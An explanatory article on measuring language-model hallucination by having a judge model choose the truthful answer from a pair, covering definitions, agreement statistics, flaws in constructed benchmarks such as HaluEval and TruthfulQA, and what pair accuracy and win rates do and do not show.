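# Measuring LLM hallucination by having a judge model rank pairs of answers

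## What is being measured, and what takes the place of the human label?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produces fluent statements that are false or unsupported by its source material. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. The obvious way to measure how often a model hallucinates is to have people check its answers one at a time, but this is slow. Some evaluations instead show a language model two answers to the same question, ask it which one is truthful, and combine many such choices into a score, so that no person has to label each answer.

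To compare "Canberra" and "Sydney" as answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", the tester pastes the question and both answers into a prompt. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who named the practice, published a well-known template in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. It has slots for the question and each answer, and it instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, briefly explain its comparison and finish with a fixed code for A, B or a tie. Under the original instructions, the judge picks the better answer overall, considering factors that include accuracy, helpfulness, depth and creativity. Someone testing for hallucination would ask for the truthful answer instead.

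Suppose the judge writes that Sydney is the largest city but Canberra is the capital, and ends with the code for A. A script finds the code and stores the letter. The tester put Canberra in slot A and knows that Canberra is right, so the script counts one correct choice. (Zheng and colleagues preferred the more careful method of running the prompt again with the answers swapped and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times.) The data are one letter per pair, and the same letter can mean different things.

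### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summaries then used it for any passage that the original document did not support, even a true one. As models began to answer questions from memory, without a source document, many researchers came to use it for fluent content that is wrong.

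These meanings can conflict on a single answer. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. The model is asked where Holmes lives and replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state in advance which "reference world" they check claims against, and which source takes priority when two conflict. An answer then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world.

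The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps both meanings, dividing hallucination into factuality hallucination (conflict with world knowledge) and faithfulness hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) drops factuality from the definition and defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. By this definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That distinction may help a developer diagnose an error, but a judge comparing two answers cannot see the training data. The workable definition for pair tests is therefore the broader one, in which a hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or unsupported.

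"False" and "unsupported" still come apart, and a third answer to the Australian question shows where. Many question sets come with a short reference answer, here "Canberra". Let a model reply "Canberra, founded in 1913". The date is right, but the reference does not contain it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, separate two criteria that treat this answer differently. Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer fails if any of its claims lacks support in the supplied text or reference answer. Under *factual correctness*, it fails only if it contains a contradiction or a false specific claim. With a for the answer, R for the reference and 1 for "hallucination", their definitions come to this:

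- faithfulness(a, R) = 1 if a contains some claim that R does not support, otherwise 0
- correctness(a, R) = 1 if a contains some claim that R contradicts, or some specific, checkable claim that is false, otherwise 0

| Answer (reference: "Canberra") | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | passes | passes |
| Sydney | fails | fails |
| Canberra, founded in 1850 | fails | fails |
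| Canberra, founded in 1913 | fails | passes |

The third row fails on both criteria because the label covers the whole answer, which includes an invented date as well as the correct capital. The two criteria give different labels only in the last row. Chatbots often add details of that kind, and Valjakka and colleagues found that most judges they tested agreed better with human labels of factual correctness when the prompt asked for that criterion. The right criterion depends on the task, and for a summary of a document it is usually support from the document.

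The choice between reference faithfulness and factual correctness also matters for pairs. If a judge is asked whether "Canberra" or "Canberra, founded in 1913" contains no hallucination, the right choice under reference faithfulness is "Canberra". Under factual correctness, both answers are truthful, so there is no single right choice, and the judge's pick must reflect something other than factual correctness.

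Evaluators also have to decide how to label "I am not sure". Valjakka and colleagues count it as passing because it asserts nothing false. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) labels admissions of ignorance separately and excludes them from the analysis, but counts a response that fails to answer the question as hallucinated. It excluded only 2,205 of its 300,000 responses for admitting ignorance, so the choice hardly affects its results, though it could matter a good deal for a more cautious model.

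### Judges, rates and agreement

A judge, in this literature, is a language model that someone has prompted to evaluate answers, whether models or people wrote them. In *pairwise judging* it sees two answers to one question and chooses between them. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes this as a function from an instruction i and two responses to a selection:

f(i, r_m, r_n) → s, where s is either m or n

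This version doesn't allow ties, but Zheng and colleagues' template does. In *single-answer judging*, the judge receives one answer and returns a score, such as a rating from 1 to 10, or a verdict, such as "hallucinated".

Zheng and colleagues note that single-answer scores may miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise choices if the tester changes the judge model. But pairwise judging of every system against every other takes 45 comparisons per question for ten systems and 190 for twenty, while single-answer judging takes ten and twenty judgments.

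Most readers want a *hallucination rate*, the share of a system's own answers, on a stated set of questions, that contain a hallucination. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula. Each of N samples gets a 1 if it meets the condition for a hallucination and a 0 otherwise, and the rate is the sum divided by N.

The definition includes the words "on a stated set of questions" because a hallucination rate means very little unless the questions are specified. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness. The same models had a hallucination rate of 30.3% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 72.3% on HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts.

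If people have labelled even some of the answers, a tester can ask how well the judge agrees with them. The plain percentage of matching labels flatters a judge when hallucinations are rare. Imagine 100 answers of which a person marks 10 as hallucinated, and a useless judge that calls every answer truthful. The two agree on 90 answers. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic that Jacob Cohen published in 1960, removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

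κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. For two labels, *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* defines Pe as the product of the two raters' shares of "hallucinated" labels plus the product of their shares of "truthful" labels. For the useless judge, that gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

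If a judge instead catches 8 of the 10 hallucinations and wrongly flags 2 truthful answers, observed agreement rises only from 90% to 96%, but Pe is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is about 0.78. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains the fraction as the raters' agreement beyond chance, divided by the agreement beyond chance that perfect raters would have reached. A kappa of 1 therefore means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance would give.

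Human annotators do not agree perfectly either. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators working independently gave the same label to 271 of 300 answers (90.3%), for a kappa of 0.808. That figure is a useful comparison when a judge's agreement is imperfect.

### What "without human labels" can mean

Researchers avoid human labels mostly to save money and time. Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". In the annotation procedure of Valjakka and colleagues, for example, the annotator has to pick out each specific claim, compare it with the reference and, if the reference does not settle it, check Wikipedia or search the web.

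*Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of a human evaluator at more than $16 an hour and the cost of its automatic method at less than $0.30 per thousand samples. If a person took one minute per answer, checking a thousand answers would cost about $270 in wages, though answers containing dates would probably take longer. At the same rate, the 300,000 responses in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* would take 5,000 hours and cost $80,000 to label. That study used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet to label them instead.

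"Without human labels" is a loose phrase, however, and it covers three situations that offer very different guarantees.

In one of them, the tester uses a *constructed pair*, which joins a truthful answer to a deliberately false one, and so knows the right choice from how the pair was made. Wei and colleagues generate such answers with a model. For a question about eating watermelon seeds, one answer claims that the seeds are poisonous, and a corrected version denies it. (They use these answers to decide how far to trust various models, not to test a judge.) Liu and colleagues propose going further, with artificial settings such as games or simulated databases, where the program that defines the world also determines which claims are true. If the construction worked, the tester can mark every choice right or wrong without asking anyone. But if the "false" answer happens to be true, the answer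 key is wrong, and the tester can't detect the error from the score.

*CrossHallu* (2026), a study of hallucination signals inside models, uses reference answers, but nobody checks the judge's verdicts. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and one response, and returns a one-sentence reason and a yes-or-no label. Its instructions say that a single clear factual error makes the whole response hallucinated, that an expression of uncertainty never counts as a hallucination, and that on questions about common misconceptions the judge must trust the reference over popular belief. The settings remove randomness, so a repeat run should return the same labels, including the wrong ones.

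People normally still have to compile the reference answers, but Valjakka and colleagues complain that benchmark builders often don't check whether the judge applied them properly. This check need not be large. For *HALP* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, three experts labelled 200 examples, and the GPT-4 judge matched their consensus on 97% of them. That figure is raw agreement, so how impressive it is depends on how common hallucinations were among the 200.

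The most radical methods use no reference answer at all. Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled those 300,000 responses from the question and the response alone, so the labels depended on its own knowledge. Wei and colleagues also use no reference, but they rely less on any one model. They compare an answer with those of several other models and give more weight to the models that seem more reliable on the subject. With either method, an error that the models share can be accepted as true. If a judge model had learned that Sydney was the capital of Australia, it would mark that answer correct, and its verdict would look the same as an accurate one.

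### Who gets the point

If the tester built the Canberra pair to examine the judge, the stored letter A counts as a point for the judge. A judge's *pair accuracy* is how often it picks the truthful answer over many pairs that each contain one truthful and one hallucinated answer. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark made of answer pairs, compares judges in this general way, including ordinary models given a judging prompt and models that developers trained specifically to judge.

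The tester may instead want to measure the choosing model's own knowledge, such as whether it can tell the capital of Australia from another city. *JudgeBench* also serves this purpose. It held one judging prompt fixed, swapped the underlying model and treated the result as a proxy for that model's ability. The score is calculated as before, but it is now used to claim that the model knows things, rather than that it is a reliable judge. The test is close to a multiple-choice exam, because somebody else wrote the options and the model never had to compose an answer.

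The two answers can also come from two systems under comparison. If one system wrote "Canberra" and the other wrote "Sydney", the first gets the point, and the judge serves only as the measuring instrument. The usual summary is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the judge chooses one system's answer over another's. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports such win rates. Its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, read pairs of model outputs for 500 questions that users had asked chatbots, and either named the output it preferred or declared a tie. The judge was asked for a preference, so the winning answer was not necessarily the more truthful one.

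A hallucination rate measures errors in the answers a system writes itself. Pair accuracy measures choices between answers that the chooser may not have written. A win rate measures a system's own answers, but only relative to a rival's, so a system can beat a poor rival while still getting a third of its answers wrong. All of these scores appear in work on hallucination and are easy to produce. Which of them, if any, measures how often a model hallucinates?

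## Where do the truthful and hallucinated answers come from?

Testers can make a constructed pair by having a language model write the false answer, altering a correct answer with a fixed rule, or having people write both answers. Each method gives a different reason to trust the label and leaves different accidental clues in the wording. These clues may let a judge choose correctly without knowing the facts.

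### A model writes the false answer

The best-known set of this kind is HaluEval, which Li, Cheng and colleagues released in 2023. For its question-answering part they took questions from HotpotQA, along with the reference answers and the Wikipedia passages behind them. They then had ChatGPT produce the hallucinations in two stages:

1. *Generation.* ChatGPT received the passage, the question and the correct answer, with instructions describing ways to go wrong, such as misunderstanding the question or contradicting the facts. It wrote two false candidates, one in reply to a single long prompt and one after a series of shorter instructions.
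2. *Filtering.* ChatGPT compared the two candidates and kept the more plausible one, so that the remaining answer would be hard to spot.

The label on the true answer comes from HotpotQA, while the label on the false answer is correct only if ChatGPT followed its instruction to write a false one. Filtering does little to catch mistakes, because it selects for plausibility, and a true answer mislabeled as false would be very plausible. Li and colleagues showed the models they tested one answer at a time, but the data contain both answers to each question, so other researchers can use them for pairwise judging.

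*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detectors, finds that HaluEval's hallucinated answers tend to be longer than its truthful ones. In the question-answering part, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and truthful ones 2.3, according to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026). With pairs like "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which is also its largest city", someone who knew no geography could do well by always picking the shorter answer.

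To test how well such clues identify hallucinated answers, Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on six features of an answer's wording: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long the words are and how often they repeat. The classifier has no access to the question. On HaluEval's question-answering part, it reached an AUC of 0.973, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it had a 97.3% chance of rating a randomly chosen truthful answer above a randomly chosen hallucinated one.

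The problem also affects other benchmarks. HaluBench, a later collection, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval, and on those the same six features give an AUC of 0.971. In MedHallu, a medical set, a model wrote false versions of research conclusions. The six features reach an AUC of 0.821 there, but word count alone reaches only 0.710, so trimming the answers to equal length would not have removed every clue.

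This doesn't prove that a prompted judge uses the clues. The classifier learned from labelled examples that short answers were usually true, but a judge that has never seen HaluEval's labels would not necessarily favour them. A tendency to choose longer answers would lower its accuracy. Still, high pair accuracy on HaluEval is weak evidence of fact-checking unless the tester can rule out answer length as the explanation.

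### A generator that stopped after five tokens

Model-written answers can also go wrong because of a more basic problem, a programming mistake. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes one that produced a convincing but false result about judges.

Ballı wanted to compare judges in Turkish and English. For the Turkish pairs, a generator model read the opening of a Wikipedia article and wrote one answer faithful to the text and one that contradicted it. The English pairs came from HaluEval. DeepSeek, Google's Gemini and Z.ai's GLM then acted as judges.

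On 500 Turkish pairs written by DeepSeek, GLM had a reported "selection accuracy" of about 0.64, compared with 0.96 in English. This 32-point gap looked like a serious weakness in Turkish. It had first appeared in a trial with 50 pairs, where GLM scored 0.54 in Turkish, and it remained in the larger sample, which narrowed the 95% confidence interval for the Turkish score to between 0.60 and 0.68. A possible cause was the training text, which was mostly Chinese and English according to technical reports on the GLM family.

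Ballı then changed the model that generated the pairs. GLM scored 0.61 on a set of 200 pairs from DeepSeek, but 1.00 on Turkish pairs from Gemini. This ruled out Turkish itself as the explanation. The effect now seemed to be an interaction between the model that wrote the pairs and the model that judged them, and Ballı made that the central finding.

The real cause was that the program used the same function for judging and generating, and this function cut off every reply after five tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model produces). Five tokens are enough for a judge that only has to reply A or B, but the limit cut off DeepSeek's false answers about Wikipedia articles after about two words. Gemini's false answers came from separate code without that limit.

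Ballı found this by reading the answers. Of DeepSeek's "false" answers, 81.0% were the beginning of a chatty opening, such as the Turkish for "Of course", 12.2% were exact copies of the true answer, and 6.8% were other fragments. None was a usable hallucination. The true answers in this set had also shrunk to about two words. Even a perfect judge could only guess between identical answers, which by itself would limit its expected accuracy to about 94%.

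Ballı had already noticed that DeepSeek's answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. This difference was a clue, but Ballı explained it away by suggesting that very short answers gave the weakest judge too little to work with.

| DeepSeek's Turkish pairs | Five-token limit | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Usable false answers | 0% | 98.8% |
| Average length of a false answer | 2.1 words | 20.0 words |
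| GLM's reported selection accuracy | 0.61 (200 pairs) | 1.00 (80 pairs) |
| GLM's rate of choosing the true answer | 0.845 | 0.99 |

Ballı also changed the generation prompt during the fix to forbid chatty openings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token limit. The limit was still very likely the main cause.

A more awkward problem is that it is unclear what the 32-point drop measures. In the methods section, Ballı defines "selection" as consistency, meaning how often a judge makes the same choice when the answers are labelled A and B as when they are labelled 1 and 2. The results section reports the same quantity as accuracy. GLM's rate of choosing the true answer appears separately, as 0.845 in a table but 0.642 in the text. If the original definition applies, the drop was in consistency, and GLM's pair accuracy may have fallen much less. The false answers were defective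 under either definition, but the 32 points can't be reliably quoted as a loss of accuracy without checking the underlying data.

### How many answers should someone read?

Ballı's remedy is to read a sample of the generated answers before calculating anything. Suppose that a share p of them is faulty and that the reader picks n at random. The chance that all n are sound is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. For the reader to have at least a probability C of finding a faulty one, that chance must be no more than 1 − C, which gives

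n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If 30% of the answers are faulty and the reader wants to be 99% sure of finding one, the formula gives ln(0.01) / ln(0.7) ≈ 12.9, so 13 answers are enough. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 for every combination of generator, language and prompt. Rarer faults need more reading: 44 answers if 10% are faulty.

Ballı also wants testers to report the average length of the generated answers, the share that copy the true answer, and the share that are fragments or begin with chatty openings. If more than a few per cent have these faults, the tester should repair the set or leave it out. Ballı acknowledges not having applied this procedure to the HaluEval pairs used for English.

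The formula assumes that the reader can recognise a fault just by reading the answer. That is reasonable for an answer that breaks off after two words. But if a fluent "false" answer happens to be true, the reader has to check the facts to notice, so the constructed pairs save somewhat less human work.

### A rule alters a correct answer

A tester can also make a false answer by changing a correct one with a fixed rule, instead of asking a model to write an error. The rule might change a number, swap one name for another or insert "not". For example, "Canberra, founded in 1913" could become "Canberra, founded in 1931". The two answers have the same length and nearly the same wording, so they lack the clue that identifies the false answer in HaluEval's pairs. But rules can create other clues. If the rule always inserts "not", every false answer contains an extra negation, and a judge could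 choose correctly by avoiding it.

Making false answers by rule appeals to Ballı because a program can check each item. Software engineers use the term *test oracle* for a mechanical way of deciding whether a program's output is correct. Here, the tester can apply the rule to the correct answer again and see whether the result matches the stored false answer. No such check exists for a falsehood that a model has composed freely, because the tester has no exact text to compare it with.

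In a demonstration, Ballı wrote a script to replace the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, except for 20 that it skipped at random. A simple comparison of each sentence with its original then classified all 50 correctly, without a language model or a human reader.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the planted fault left two texts identical, which a string comparison can hardly miss. The same comparison would have found the 12.2% of copied answers in the faulty Turkish set, and a word count would have given reason to suspect the rest. The real advantage of rule-made errors is that they allow the stricter check, in which the program compares the altered text with exactly what the rule should have produced.

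Even the stricter check shows only that the text changed as planned, and the changed sentence may still be true. For example, replacing "Sydney" with "Melbourne" in "The capital of Australia is not Sydney" produces another true sentence. Ballı concedes that rule-made errors can also sound unnatural and that they cover only the kinds of mistake somebody thought to program. A judge that detects every altered date in such a set might therefore still miss an invented court case.

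### A model makes an answer worse in steps

Gatti Pinheiro, in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, describes TruthEval, a toolkit that gives a model the job of writing the errors but controls which facts it changes. It starts from a correct answer and produces five versions, numbered A0 to A4:

1. A language model paraphrases the answer without changing any facts. This is A0.
2. The program picks out the facts in the answer and ranks them by importance, using grammatical analysis and a language model.
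3. It sets aside any fact that already appears in the question.
4. It groups the remaining facts by importance and by how badly each version should go wrong.
5. A language model replaces the chosen facts with plausible errors, from minor ones in A1 to an A4 in which 80% of the facts are different.

Five versions of an answer give ten possible pairs, but only the four that include A0 contain a truthful answer. In the other six, both answers are wrong, and the judge must pick the less wrong one. Those pairs might be useful for testing how well a judge ranks errors by severity, but they don't measure pair accuracy in the sense used here. A model reworded the truthful answer too, so a judge can't succeed merely by telling a terse human reference from a model's prose, as it might with HaluEval.

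The label again depends on a model following instructions, so Gatti Pinheiro had people check a sample. For each of 20 questions, a human expert also wrote a set of five versions. Two evaluators, who didn't know which set was which, compared the human and automatic versions at each level and chose the one that better matched the intended degree of error. In 85% of cases they found no meaningful difference. This is encouraging, but the evaluators could also answer that neither version worked, so "no difference" doesn't necessarily mean that both were good. The evaluators' agreement with each other was only modest.

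Gatti Pinheiro acknowledges that some edits leave the meaning intact, so the supposedly false answer may still be true. Others introduce contradictions, which a judge could use to reject an answer without knowing anything about the subject. The steps are also uneven, because a small change can ruin a short answer but barely affect a long one.

Gatti Pinheiro used 500 such answers, five for each of 100 questions, to test single-answer judging. Performance was measured with Kendall's tau, which is −1 if scores always fall as the errors get worse and 0 if there is no relation. Models asked directly for a factuality rating got a tau between −0.70 and −0.86. Programs that split an answer into claims and checked each against the reference did better, at −0.94 to −0.96. The judges were all fairly small open models by current standards, the largest being Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, so the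 gap may not hold for stronger ones.

### People write both answers

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans designed to catch models repeating common misconceptions. One question asks for the smallest country with an area of at least one square mile. The right answer is Nauru, and the false options include Vatican City, which is tempting but too small to qualify.

When people write the answers, the label depends on their research and judgement. This avoids the risk that a generator failed to follow its instructions, but human labels can also be wrong, and some go out of date. Namjoo and colleagues set aside four of the 100 TruthfulQA questions they examined as time-sensitive.

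Lin and colleagues first intended TruthfulQA to have models write their own answers, which people or an automatic system would then rate. They also released a multiple-choice version called MC1, with one true answer and usually four or five false ones. Originally, the tester calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the other options, and counted a success if the true answer had the highest probability. *CHAIR* (Sun, 2025) describes two related scores that allow several true answers. MC2 is the share of the total probability that falls on the true answers, and MC3 is the share of true answers that score above every false one.

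Length also skews these probability scores, giving short answers an advantage whether or not they are true. A model calculates the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so each additional token tends to lower the result. In an example from Sun, a false answer of 4 tokens ranked above three true ones of 9, 11 and 13 tokens.

Many testers later showed models all the options at once and asked them to pick one. Lin and colleagues explain in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* why this was a problem. They had written many reference answers as paraphrases of one another, so that a grader would recognise different wordings of the same answer. In a multiple-choice question, those paraphrases can reveal the right option to a model that doesn't know the answer. If the options are "Sydney", "The city of Sydney", "Sydney, in New South Wales" and "Canberra", and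 only one can be right, a model can rule out the first three because they mean the same thing.

In 2025, Turner and Kurzeja used two tricks to choose answers without seeing the question. They eliminated answers that meant the same thing and picked the odd one out. According to Namjoo and colleagues, these tricks could in theory come close to the accuracy of the best models.

In response, Lin and colleagues released a version with two options, the true answer and the best false answer. They now recommend it as the default. With only one false option, a model can't find the true answer by eliminating paraphrases or picking the odd one out. The file contains 790 pairs that can be used directly for pairwise judging. It leaves out 27 questions that have no chosen "best" false answer.

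The wording of the answers in the two-option version still gives clues about which one is true. Namjoo and colleagues' six-feature classifier correctly labels 68.9% of the answers, with an AUC of 0.715. Most of the signal comes from negation. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is natural, because when a question invites people to repeat a myth, the right answer will often begin with "No". But a judge that leaned towards "No" would score higher for reasons that have little to do with knowledge.

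*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues more generally that models can often answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. Namjoo and colleagues cite its finding that a language model trained on the options alone reached 83% on the new TruthfulQA. That figure probably overstates the effect of wording, because a language model knows some facts and can recognise "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true without reading the question. The six-feature classifier can't do that, so its lower figure is better evidence of a purely superficial clue.

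Namjoo and colleagues also offer a program that weakens the superficial pattern. It repeatedly removes the pair that most strengthens the pattern and retrains the classifier, until the AUC is no higher than 0.53. Then it restores any pairs it can without exceeding that limit. This leaves 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528. The order of 14 models by accuracy stays similar (a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 would mean the same order).

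To test whether the clues could mislead a classifier, they wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the wording typical of true ones. A classifier built on the internal representations of a small Llama model and trained on the full TruthfulQA chose correctly only 26.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training it on the reduced set raised this to 45.0%. On another 131 pairs with natural wording, training on the reduced set made no clear difference for classifiers of this kind. These classifiers learned from TruthfulQA's labels, so the experiment shows how training on the benchmark can mislead a classifier, but it is weaker evidence about a judge working from a prompt.

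### Do errors made to order resemble real ones?

Even if every label is correct and the wording doesn't reveal which answer is false, constructed errors may differ from the errors that models make unprompted. ChatGPT was given the right answer when it wrote HaluEval's false ones, whereas a chatbot that hallucinates usually hasn't been given it and may be repeating a falsehood it learned in training. A judge that learned the same falsehood could do well on constructed errors but badly on the ones that matter in practice.

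Answer length gives one way to compare the two kinds of error. *The Illusion of Progress* tested two small models on questions from three standard sets, using GPT-4o-mini to compare each answer with a reference. It counted an answer as hallucinated if GPT-4o-mini judged it incorrect or if the model declined to answer. When the prompt included example answers, length alone separated hallucinated from correct answers with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.73. The models' own errors therefore also tended to be longer, but length was a far weaker clue than in HaluEval. Refusals may explain some of the difference in length, since "I don't have enough information" is longer than "Canberra". They can't explain all of it, because the highest AUC came from a test in which the model refused only 11 of 3,842 questions.

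*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports a larger contrast for automatic hallucination detectors, most of which look for signals inside a model instead of asking a judge. Some detectors reached AUCs between 0.85 and 1.00 on sets with ready-made true and false answers. All 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, roughly the level of guessing, on RAGTruth, where models wrote answers from retrieved documents and human experts labelled them afterwards. RAGTruth also differs from the other sets in its task, so the origin of the errors may not be the only reason for the gap.

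Two of the detectors did much better on HaluBench, with AUCs of about 0.91. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat this as success on freely generated answers. But about two thirds of HaluBench consists of the HaluEval examples that Namjoo and colleagues traced, so the old difference in length may have contributed here too.

Constructed errors still let a tester check whether a judge notices a wrong date, or include a dangerous mistake that a good model rarely makes. A judge that fails on simple, clearly false answers is unlikely to be much use on subtle ones. Success is harder to interpret. After Ballı's repair, GLM chose the true answer 99% of the time, but this may only mean that an answer written to contradict a passage is easy to spot when the passage is available.

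*JudgeBench* takes both answers in a pair from the same model, which brings the errors closer to natural ones. Neither answer comes with a label, though, so the tester again needs an independent way to determine which is right.

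## What does a score from ranked pairs measure?

Suppose the tester has solved all of these problems, so that every label is right, the wording doesn't reveal which answer is false, and the false answers resemble natural ones. A judge reads 1,000 pairs and picks the truthful answer in 930 of them, so its pair accuracy is 93%. The remaining 7% is the judge's error rate on this test, not a hallucination rate. Half of the 2,000 answers are false because the tester put one false answer in every pair, and that share would be the same whether the chatbots people use hallucinated on 2% of questions or on 60%.

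A score from ranked pairs doesn't measure how often a real system hallucinates, even if both answers in each pair come from that system. To make the pairs, the tester has to keep only the questions on which the system gave one right answer and one wrong one. Working out how often it hallucinates also requires the questions it got right every time or wrong every time.

### Ranking within a question and across questions

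Pair accuracy is closely related to AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC), which Namjoo and colleagues used for their six-feature classifier. AUROC compares a random truthful answer with a random hallucinated one, usually from different questions, whereas a pairwise judge compares two answers to the same question.

Scores can have a high AUROC because they separate easy questions from hard ones, even if they can't pick out a correct answer to either. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. On the easy question, nine answers are correct and all ten get a score of 1. On the hard question, one answer is correct and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question, because every answer to the same question has the same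 score.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) defines a measure called within-question discrimination that avoids this problem. It takes pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect, and counts how often the correct one has the higher score. This is pair accuracy, calculated from scores instead of a judge's choices.

The gap between the two kinds of ranking also appears in real data. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of how certain a model was while writing an answer, using five models and questions in mathematics and science. For every combination of model and measure, certainty predicted which questions a model tended to get right better than it predicted which answers to the same question were right. For GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question results were close to guessing. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern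 for a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe's AUROC was lower within questions than overall on every dataset.

These studies measured models' confidence, not judges' verdicts. Still, a judge that scores single answers could have the same weakness if it gave low scores to everything written about an obscure subject. A high AUROC would then be a poor predictor of how well it would rank pairs.

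The mismatch can also go the other way, which matters more for hallucination rates. Suppose a judge gives these scores out of 10:

| | Truthful answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Question 2 | 6 | 4 |

The judge ranks both pairs correctly, so its pair accuracy is 100%. To label each answer, however, the tester needs a cut-off score above which answers count as truthful. The cut-off would have to be at least 7 to reject the false answer to question 1 and below 6 to accept the truthful answer to question 2, which is impossible. The AUROC over all four answers is only 0.75, because in one of the four comparisons between a truthful and a false answer, the truthful one scores lower (6 against 7).

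The cut-off also determines the reported hallucination rate. With a cut-off of 5 the rate is 25%, and with a cut-off of 8 it is 75%. The true rate in this small set is 50%. A cut-off of 6.5 gives 50%, but only because two errors cancel out. The false answer that scored 7 passes, and the truthful answer that scored 6 fails.

With pairwise judging, the tester doesn't have these scores and knows only that the truthful answer won each time. The results would be the same if the scores on question 2 had been 3 and 1, or 10 and 8. Adding a constant to both scores on a question never changes which answer wins, so the tester can't tell from the results whether either answer is good enough.

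### What goes into a win rate

When the two answers come from real systems, A and B, the systems themselves produced any hallucinations, so the win rate should depend on how often each one hallucinates. We can derive this relationship with simple algebra.

Let a and b be the hallucination rates of A and B on the same set of questions. Each question falls into one of three groups:

- Only B hallucinates, on a share p_B of the questions. The judge correctly chooses A with probability r.
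- Only A hallucinates, on a share p_A. The judge wrongly chooses A with probability 1 − r.
- Both or neither hallucinate, on a share c. The judge chooses A with probability s.

Here r is the judge's pair accuracy on pairs with exactly one hallucinated answer, and the algebra assumes that it is the same whichever system wrote the truthful one. Adding up A's wins gives its win rate:

w = r × p_B + (1 − r) × p_A + s × c

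Questions on which both systems hallucinate count equally towards a and b, so they cancel out in the difference, and b − a = p_B − p_A. The three shares must also add up to 1, so p_A + p_B = 1 − c. Solving these two equations for p_A and p_B and substituting them into the first gives

w = 0.5 + (r − 0.5)(b − a) + c(s − 0.5)

The derivation holds whether or not the systems make their errors independently, but independence affects the value of c. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* proves a special case, in which a question has only two possible answers, the models answer independently and the better answer always wins. The gap between the models' win shares then equals the gap between their chances of giving the better answer.

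A perfect judge (r = 1) with no preference between equally truthful answers (s = 0.5) gives A a win rate of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 55% if A hallucinates on 5% of questions and B on 15%. A's win rate is also 55% if the rates are 60% and 70%, so the win rate doesn't show whether A is fairly reliable or wrong more often than not.

A less accurate judge shrinks the gap between the two systems' scores. If the judge's accuracy r is 0.75, hallucination rates of 5% and 15% give a win rate of 52.5%, the same as a perfect judge would give two systems only five points apart. If r is 0.5, the score doesn't reflect the difference in hallucination at all. This makes a win rate hard to interpret without a measurement of r for that judge on similar questions.

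The last term of the formula is a bigger problem. Suppose A and B each hallucinate on 10% of questions, independently of each other. They both hallucinate on 1% of questions and neither does on 81%, so c is 82%. If the judge picks A for its style in 60% of those cases, the win rate is 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 58.2%. Someone who assumed a perfect judge with no style preference would double the excess over 50% and conclude that A hallucinates on about 16 percentage points fewer questions than B, when their rates are the same.

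Style can even give the system that hallucinates more the higher win rate. If A hallucinates on 15% of questions and B on 5%, again independently, the same preference gives A a win rate of about 53%.

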